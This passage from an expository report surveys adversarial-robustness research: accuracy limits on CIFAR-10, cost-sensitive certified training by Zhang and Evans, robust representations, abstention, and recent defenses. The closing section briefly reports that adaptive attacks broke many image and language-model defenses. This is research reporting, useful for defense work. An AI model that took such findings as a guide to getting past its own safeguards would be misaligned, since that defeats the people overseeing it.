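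The assumed error of 8% is already out of date. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended models with a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model listed there at a budget of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and an ordinary error of 6.4%. That robust accuracy is 9 points higher than that of the best model in Zhang and Evans's comparison and 28 points higher than that of Madry's. The 82% limit does not apply to this model because its ordinary error is below 8%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 74.97% with an ordinary error of only 4.2%. They trained a transformer, a newer kind of network, mostly on computer-generated pictures. Ordinary error could fall further, since the best undefended classifiers get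 only 0.5% of the pictures wrong.

### Later work on the limits

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached a different estimate of the limit by extrapolating from training runs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of generated data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

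The team looked at the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled its best model, which had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify them. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer fitted their original labels, and some clearly showed a different object. If people got all the other test pictures right, their average score would also be about 90%. Three researchers are a very small sample, but the finding exposes a problem with comparing 82% with 75%. The Virginia definition counts a model as right if its answer fits the altered picture, while RobustBench scores the answer against the original label, even if the attack has turned a horse into something else. The two measures could therefore disagree on as many as 7% of the test pictures. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 pictures, their model's score rose to 79.49%.

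Later authors have mostly agreed that concentration is not the main cause. In *It Is All About Data* (2023), Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers and listed concentration as one of several properties of data that affect robustness, along with the number of examples, the distance between classes and the share of wrong labels. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that concentration probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, and that a robust classifier may exist but be hard to find.

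The number of dimensions still seems to matter. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to several resolutions, which changed the number of dimensions but not the subjects. As the resolution rose, the pictures in each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space. The impossibility theorems assume classes that are much more spread out, so this finding adds separate support for the Virginia result. But attacks also became easier as the resolution rose, on every type of network they tested. They could not tell whether the cause was the way real pictures are distributed in high-dimensional space or the design of the networks.

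## Which errors should a defense prevent?

Robust accuracy counts every successful attack equally, so a malware detector loses as much for a false alarm as for passing a malicious program as harmless. Evans objected to this in May 2018, a few months before the Center began, in a keynote at a workshop on deep learning and security titled *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018). He argued that the prevailing definitions were "unlikely to be the right ones", referring to the usual definition, in which a change that is small by some simple measure of distance alters the model's answer.

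One of Evans's complaints was that every model with boundaries has adversarial examples. A classifier that gives more than one answer has to switch between them somewhere, and inputs on either side of the switch can be almost identical, so even a perfect classifier fails by this standard. In the Bertinoro lectures a year later, he compared this standard with the definition behind the impossibility theorem, which checks the model's answer against the true label of the altered input. A perfect classifier passes that test, but anyone with a reliable way to get the true labels would not need the classifier. He suggested ways around the problem, such as testing only realistic starting inputs or worrying only about particular wrong answers.

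Evans also called the distance limit a "very unnatural" restriction on the attacker. For malware, he preferred what he called an oracle definition, which the PDF attack had followed. If f is the detector and B(x) is what program x does when someone runs it, then x′ is an adversarial example when f(x′) = benign and B(x′) = B(x). The two files need not resemble each other. Running both programs shows whether they behave the same way, but for pictures the only oracle is human perception. He counted six papers at the workshop that used the distance definition and three that used an oracle.

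Evans's remaining complaint was that all adversarial examples count equally under the usual definition. It led to one of Virginia's first Center papers, *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), which Xiao Zhang wrote with him. The paper acknowledges award 1804603 and one other NSF grant.

### Proving that no attack will work

Zhang and Evans wanted certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change to an input within the budget alters the model's prediction. They adapted a method from Wong and Kolter's 2017 paper, *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*.

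A neural network gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest score. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the network can produce a set of possible scores for one picture. The picture is safe if the correct class scores highest everywhere in that set. The set has a complicated shape because each neuron in these networks applies a function called ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and keeps positive ones. Wong and Kolter therefore enclosed the set in a larger convex one, without dents or holes, which is much easier to search.

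They built the larger set neuron by neuron. Suppose that the permitted changes can move a neuron's input ẑ anywhere between ℓ and u. If ℓ and u have the same sign, the neuron behaves like a straight line and needs no approximation. Otherwise they let its output z take any value that satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

With ℓ = −1 and u = 3, a real neuron outputs 1 when its input is 1, while the relaxed neuron can output anything from 1 to 1.5. All the conditions are now linear, so finding the smallest amount by which the correct class leads another class is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem.

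Solving a linear program for every picture and every wrong class would still take too long. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a guaranteed lower bound, J, on the correct class's lead over a wrong one. If J is positive for every wrong class, no attack within the budget can succeed. A negative J does not prove that an attack would succeed, because the enlarged set may include scores that no attack within the budget can produce. J is quick enough to calculate during training, so developers can train a network to raise it. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, they produced a network whose error is guaranteed to stay below 5.8% under any attack within that budget.

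### Putting a price on each error

Zhang and Evans added a cost matrix C to this method. The entry C_jk is the harm done when an attacker alters an input of class j so that the model classifies it as class k, and it is zero if the defender does not care about that error. Their main measure, the *cost-sensitive robust error*, is the share of inputs that the method cannot certify against every harmful error, counting only inputs from classes with at least one such error.

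Evans used malware to explain the idea at Bertinoro. Passing a malicious program as benign has a weight of 1, and the reverse error has a weight of 0. A false alarm is a nuisance in daily use, but an attacker seldom gains anything by causing one. Suppose a test set has 1,000 malicious programs and 1,000 benign ones. Model A has certificates for 900 malicious programs and 600 benign ones, and model B has them for 980 and 400. If all errors count equally, A is better, with 25% of programs uncertified compared with 31% for B. The cost-sensitive measure counts only the malicious programs, and B does much better on it, with 2% uncertified compared with 10% for A.

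The training objective has two parts:

average classification loss + α · Σ_j [average over inputs x in class j of log(1 + Σ_k C_jk · exp(−J(x, j, k)))]

The outer sum covers the classes with a costly error, and J(x, j, k) is the guaranteed lead of class j over class k. A malicious program with a lead of 2 adds about 0.13 to its class's average penalty, and one with a lead of −2 adds about 2.13. Benign programs add nothing to this part, but they do count in the classification loss. Without that loss, training could produce a model that labels every program malicious, which would stop attackers from evading it but make it useless. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

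### Tests on digits and small pictures

Zhang and Evans compared their networks with networks trained using Wong and Kolter's method to resist all errors equally. The budget for altering a picture was 0.2 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. On unaltered pictures, the comparison networks had error rates of 3.39% on MNIST and 31.80% on CIFAR-10.

| Costly errors | Uncertified, equal costs (%) | Uncertified, cost-sensitive (%) | Error without attack, cost-sensitive (%) |
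|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 taken for 9 | 10.08 | 1.02 | 3.00 |
| MNIST: 8 taken for any other digit | 22.28 | 5.75 | 3.37 |
| MNIST: any other digit taken for 1 | 2.23 | 0.14 | 3.29 |
| MNIST: even digit taken for any other | 13.13 | 9.44 | 2.82 |
| CIFAR-10: frog taken for bird | 19.90 | 1.20 | 27.88 |
| CIFAR-10: dog taken for anything else | 57.20 | 28.90 | 30.69 |
| CIFAR-10: animal taken for vehicle | 16.67 | 7.42 | 26.65 |
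| CIFAR-10: vehicle taken for animal | 12.07 | 8.00 | 27.60 |

The improvement was generally larger when the defense targeted fewer kinds of error. Zhang and Evans explained that ordinary robust training uses much of a network's capacity to prevent unimportant errors. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, because the cost-sensitive networks also made fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures. But they were still poor classifiers, and the maximum change allowed to each pixel was a quarter of the 8/255 used in the group's work on intrinsic robustness.

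Some errors can also be assigned higher costs than others. In an example loosely based on check forgery, the pair set the cost of turning a digit into a larger one at the square of the difference, so turning a 1 into a 9 costs 64. Their training reduced the average certified cost per digit from 2.245 to 0.947. Weighting errors by cost is not a defense by itself. In a similar test, an older kind of cost-sensitive training that ignores attackers reduced the cost of everyday mistakes from 0.054 to 0.016 per digit but left the cost under attack at 85.197, the same as for a network with no special training.

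Mistaking a frog for a bird causes no financial loss. Zhang and Evans admitted that both collections are "toy datasets" with no obvious security costs, and said they chose the cost matrices to represent different kinds of task. The experiments therefore show that the training responds to the costs a defender supplies. They don't show whether it would work well with real costs.

### Does the defender know the costs?

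A defender has to fill in the matrix before training. Two classes need two numbers, but 100 classes need 9,900, and Zhang and Evans gave no method for choosing them. Their best answer to this problem is that a defender who skips the matrix is still making a choice, because ordinary robust training in effect weights every error equally. In most security work, a rough matrix is probably better than equal weights, but a badly wrong one could leave the model unprotected against the error an attacker wants.

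Xiao Zhang later returned to the problem at CISPA, a German research center, with more realistic costs. In *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023) classified pictures of skin lesions and made calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as costly as the reverse. They used randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. A larger majority guarantees that the answer will stay the same under larger changes to the picture. Their method achieved 34.4% certified cost-sensitive robustness, compared with 21.7% for the best older method. But even with no attacker, the model recognized only 41.3% of the malignant lesions, which would be a more urgent problem for a hospital than its vulnerability to attack.

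The newer method also works on networks too large for the 2018 one. In a CIFAR-10 comparison that treated one type of misclassification as serious, the two methods certified similar shares of pictures, 93.5% and 92.4%, but overall accuracy was 80.9% with the newer method and 61.2% with the older.

The other obvious objection, which Zhang and Evans conceded too, is that real attackers do not keep to small changes. They wrote that the usual distances are a poor measure of what people see as similar, and that rotating a picture or other simple geometric changes can also fool a model. They hoped that results from simplified problems would eventually carry over to realistic ones, but said this would first take considerable progress. That is a fair defense of basic research, but it does not resolve Evans's complaint about the distance limit. Their own leading example is malware, and a certificate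 for small changes would not have stopped the PDF attack.

### Protecting features before the task is known

Some developers train one network to extract features from pictures and let others build classifiers on top of it. These developers can't write a cost matrix because they don't know the eventual task. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) looked for features that would be hard to disturb whatever the task. The paper acknowledges the Center's award.

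Mutual information measures how much the features reveal about the input. An attacker who alters the inputs can reduce it, and the authors call the largest possible reduction the representation's vulnerability. Let I be the information that remains after the worst permitted change. For a task with K equally common classes, they proved that every classifier built on the features has an adversarial risk of at least

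1 − (I + log 2)/log K

The most informative robust network tested on CIFAR-10 had an estimated I of 1.08. With ten classes, the formula limits any classifier that uses the network's features to a robust accuracy of 77%. Robust networks reached about 50%, so the limit is fairly loose.

Sicheng Zhu and his colleagues then trained a network, without any labels, to keep I as high as possible. They trained a small classifier on top of it with adversarial examples. The classifier reached a robust accuracy of 31.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 15.1% for the same classifier on ordinary features. Training the whole network with labels and adversarial examples gave 40.5%. These scores were measured against one standard attack, and the calculation of I relies on a search that may miss the worst change. Zhu and his colleagues said their results were not enough to produce strongly robust models.

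### Declining to answer

A classifier can also avoid a serious error by giving no answer. Zhang and Evans tested this in their later paper on label uncertainty, the score for how much people disagree with a picture's label. They had an existing robust CIFAR-10 model skip the 2% of test pictures with scores above 0.7. Robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, and ordinary accuracy from 89.7% to 90.3%.

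The gain is small mainly because the model skipped only 200 of the 10,000 test pictures. It had classified 5,950 pictures correctly under attack, so if all 200 skipped pictures had been failures, the score would have been 5,950 out of 9,800, or 60.7%. The actual result implies that about 170 of them were failures. Human disagreement is therefore a good guide to where this model fails, but about 3,900 vulnerable pictures remained, and people find most of those easy to label.

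The experiment also relied on human labels for the test pictures, which a working system would not have. Such a system would have to estimate the uncertainty of a new picture that an attacker may already have altered, and a model's own predictions are a poor substitute for human labels. Abstention is therefore promising but not yet a finished defense.

### Defenses in 2025 and 2026

At Bertinoro, Evans put the chance of success that a field allows an attacker at 2⁻¹²⁸ in cryptography, 2⁻³² in system security and 2⁻¹, or one half, in adversarial machine learning. The best public CIFAR-10 models now have a robust accuracy of about 75%, so an attacker succeeds about one time in four, even when limited to small changes to the image.

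Certified defenses have improved, but researchers still test many of them on small problems. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses seven-layer networks, and its perturbation limits for CIFAR-10 include the 2/255 that Zhang and Evans used in 2018. Smoothing methods can handle larger networks and images. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certificates for 44.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.75 and 32.7% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1.5.

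Defenses without proofs have a worse record. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), researchers have broken more than 50 published defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense. The paper predicted that this pattern was unlikely to recur with language models, because testing them costs so much that few outsiders would try. Later that year, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken 12 recent language-model defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time. For most of the 12, the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

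Evans's question about definitions has become harder with language models. A distance limit is artificial, but it lets researchers agree on whether an attack has succeeded, whereas deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful takes judgment. *Position* (2025) argues that progress was slow even on small changes to pictures, and that the field has now moved to problems that are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that testers regularly miss a model's failures before its release. It calls for clearer guidance on how much risk developers should accept when the evidence is this incomplete, and which other safeguards they should add.
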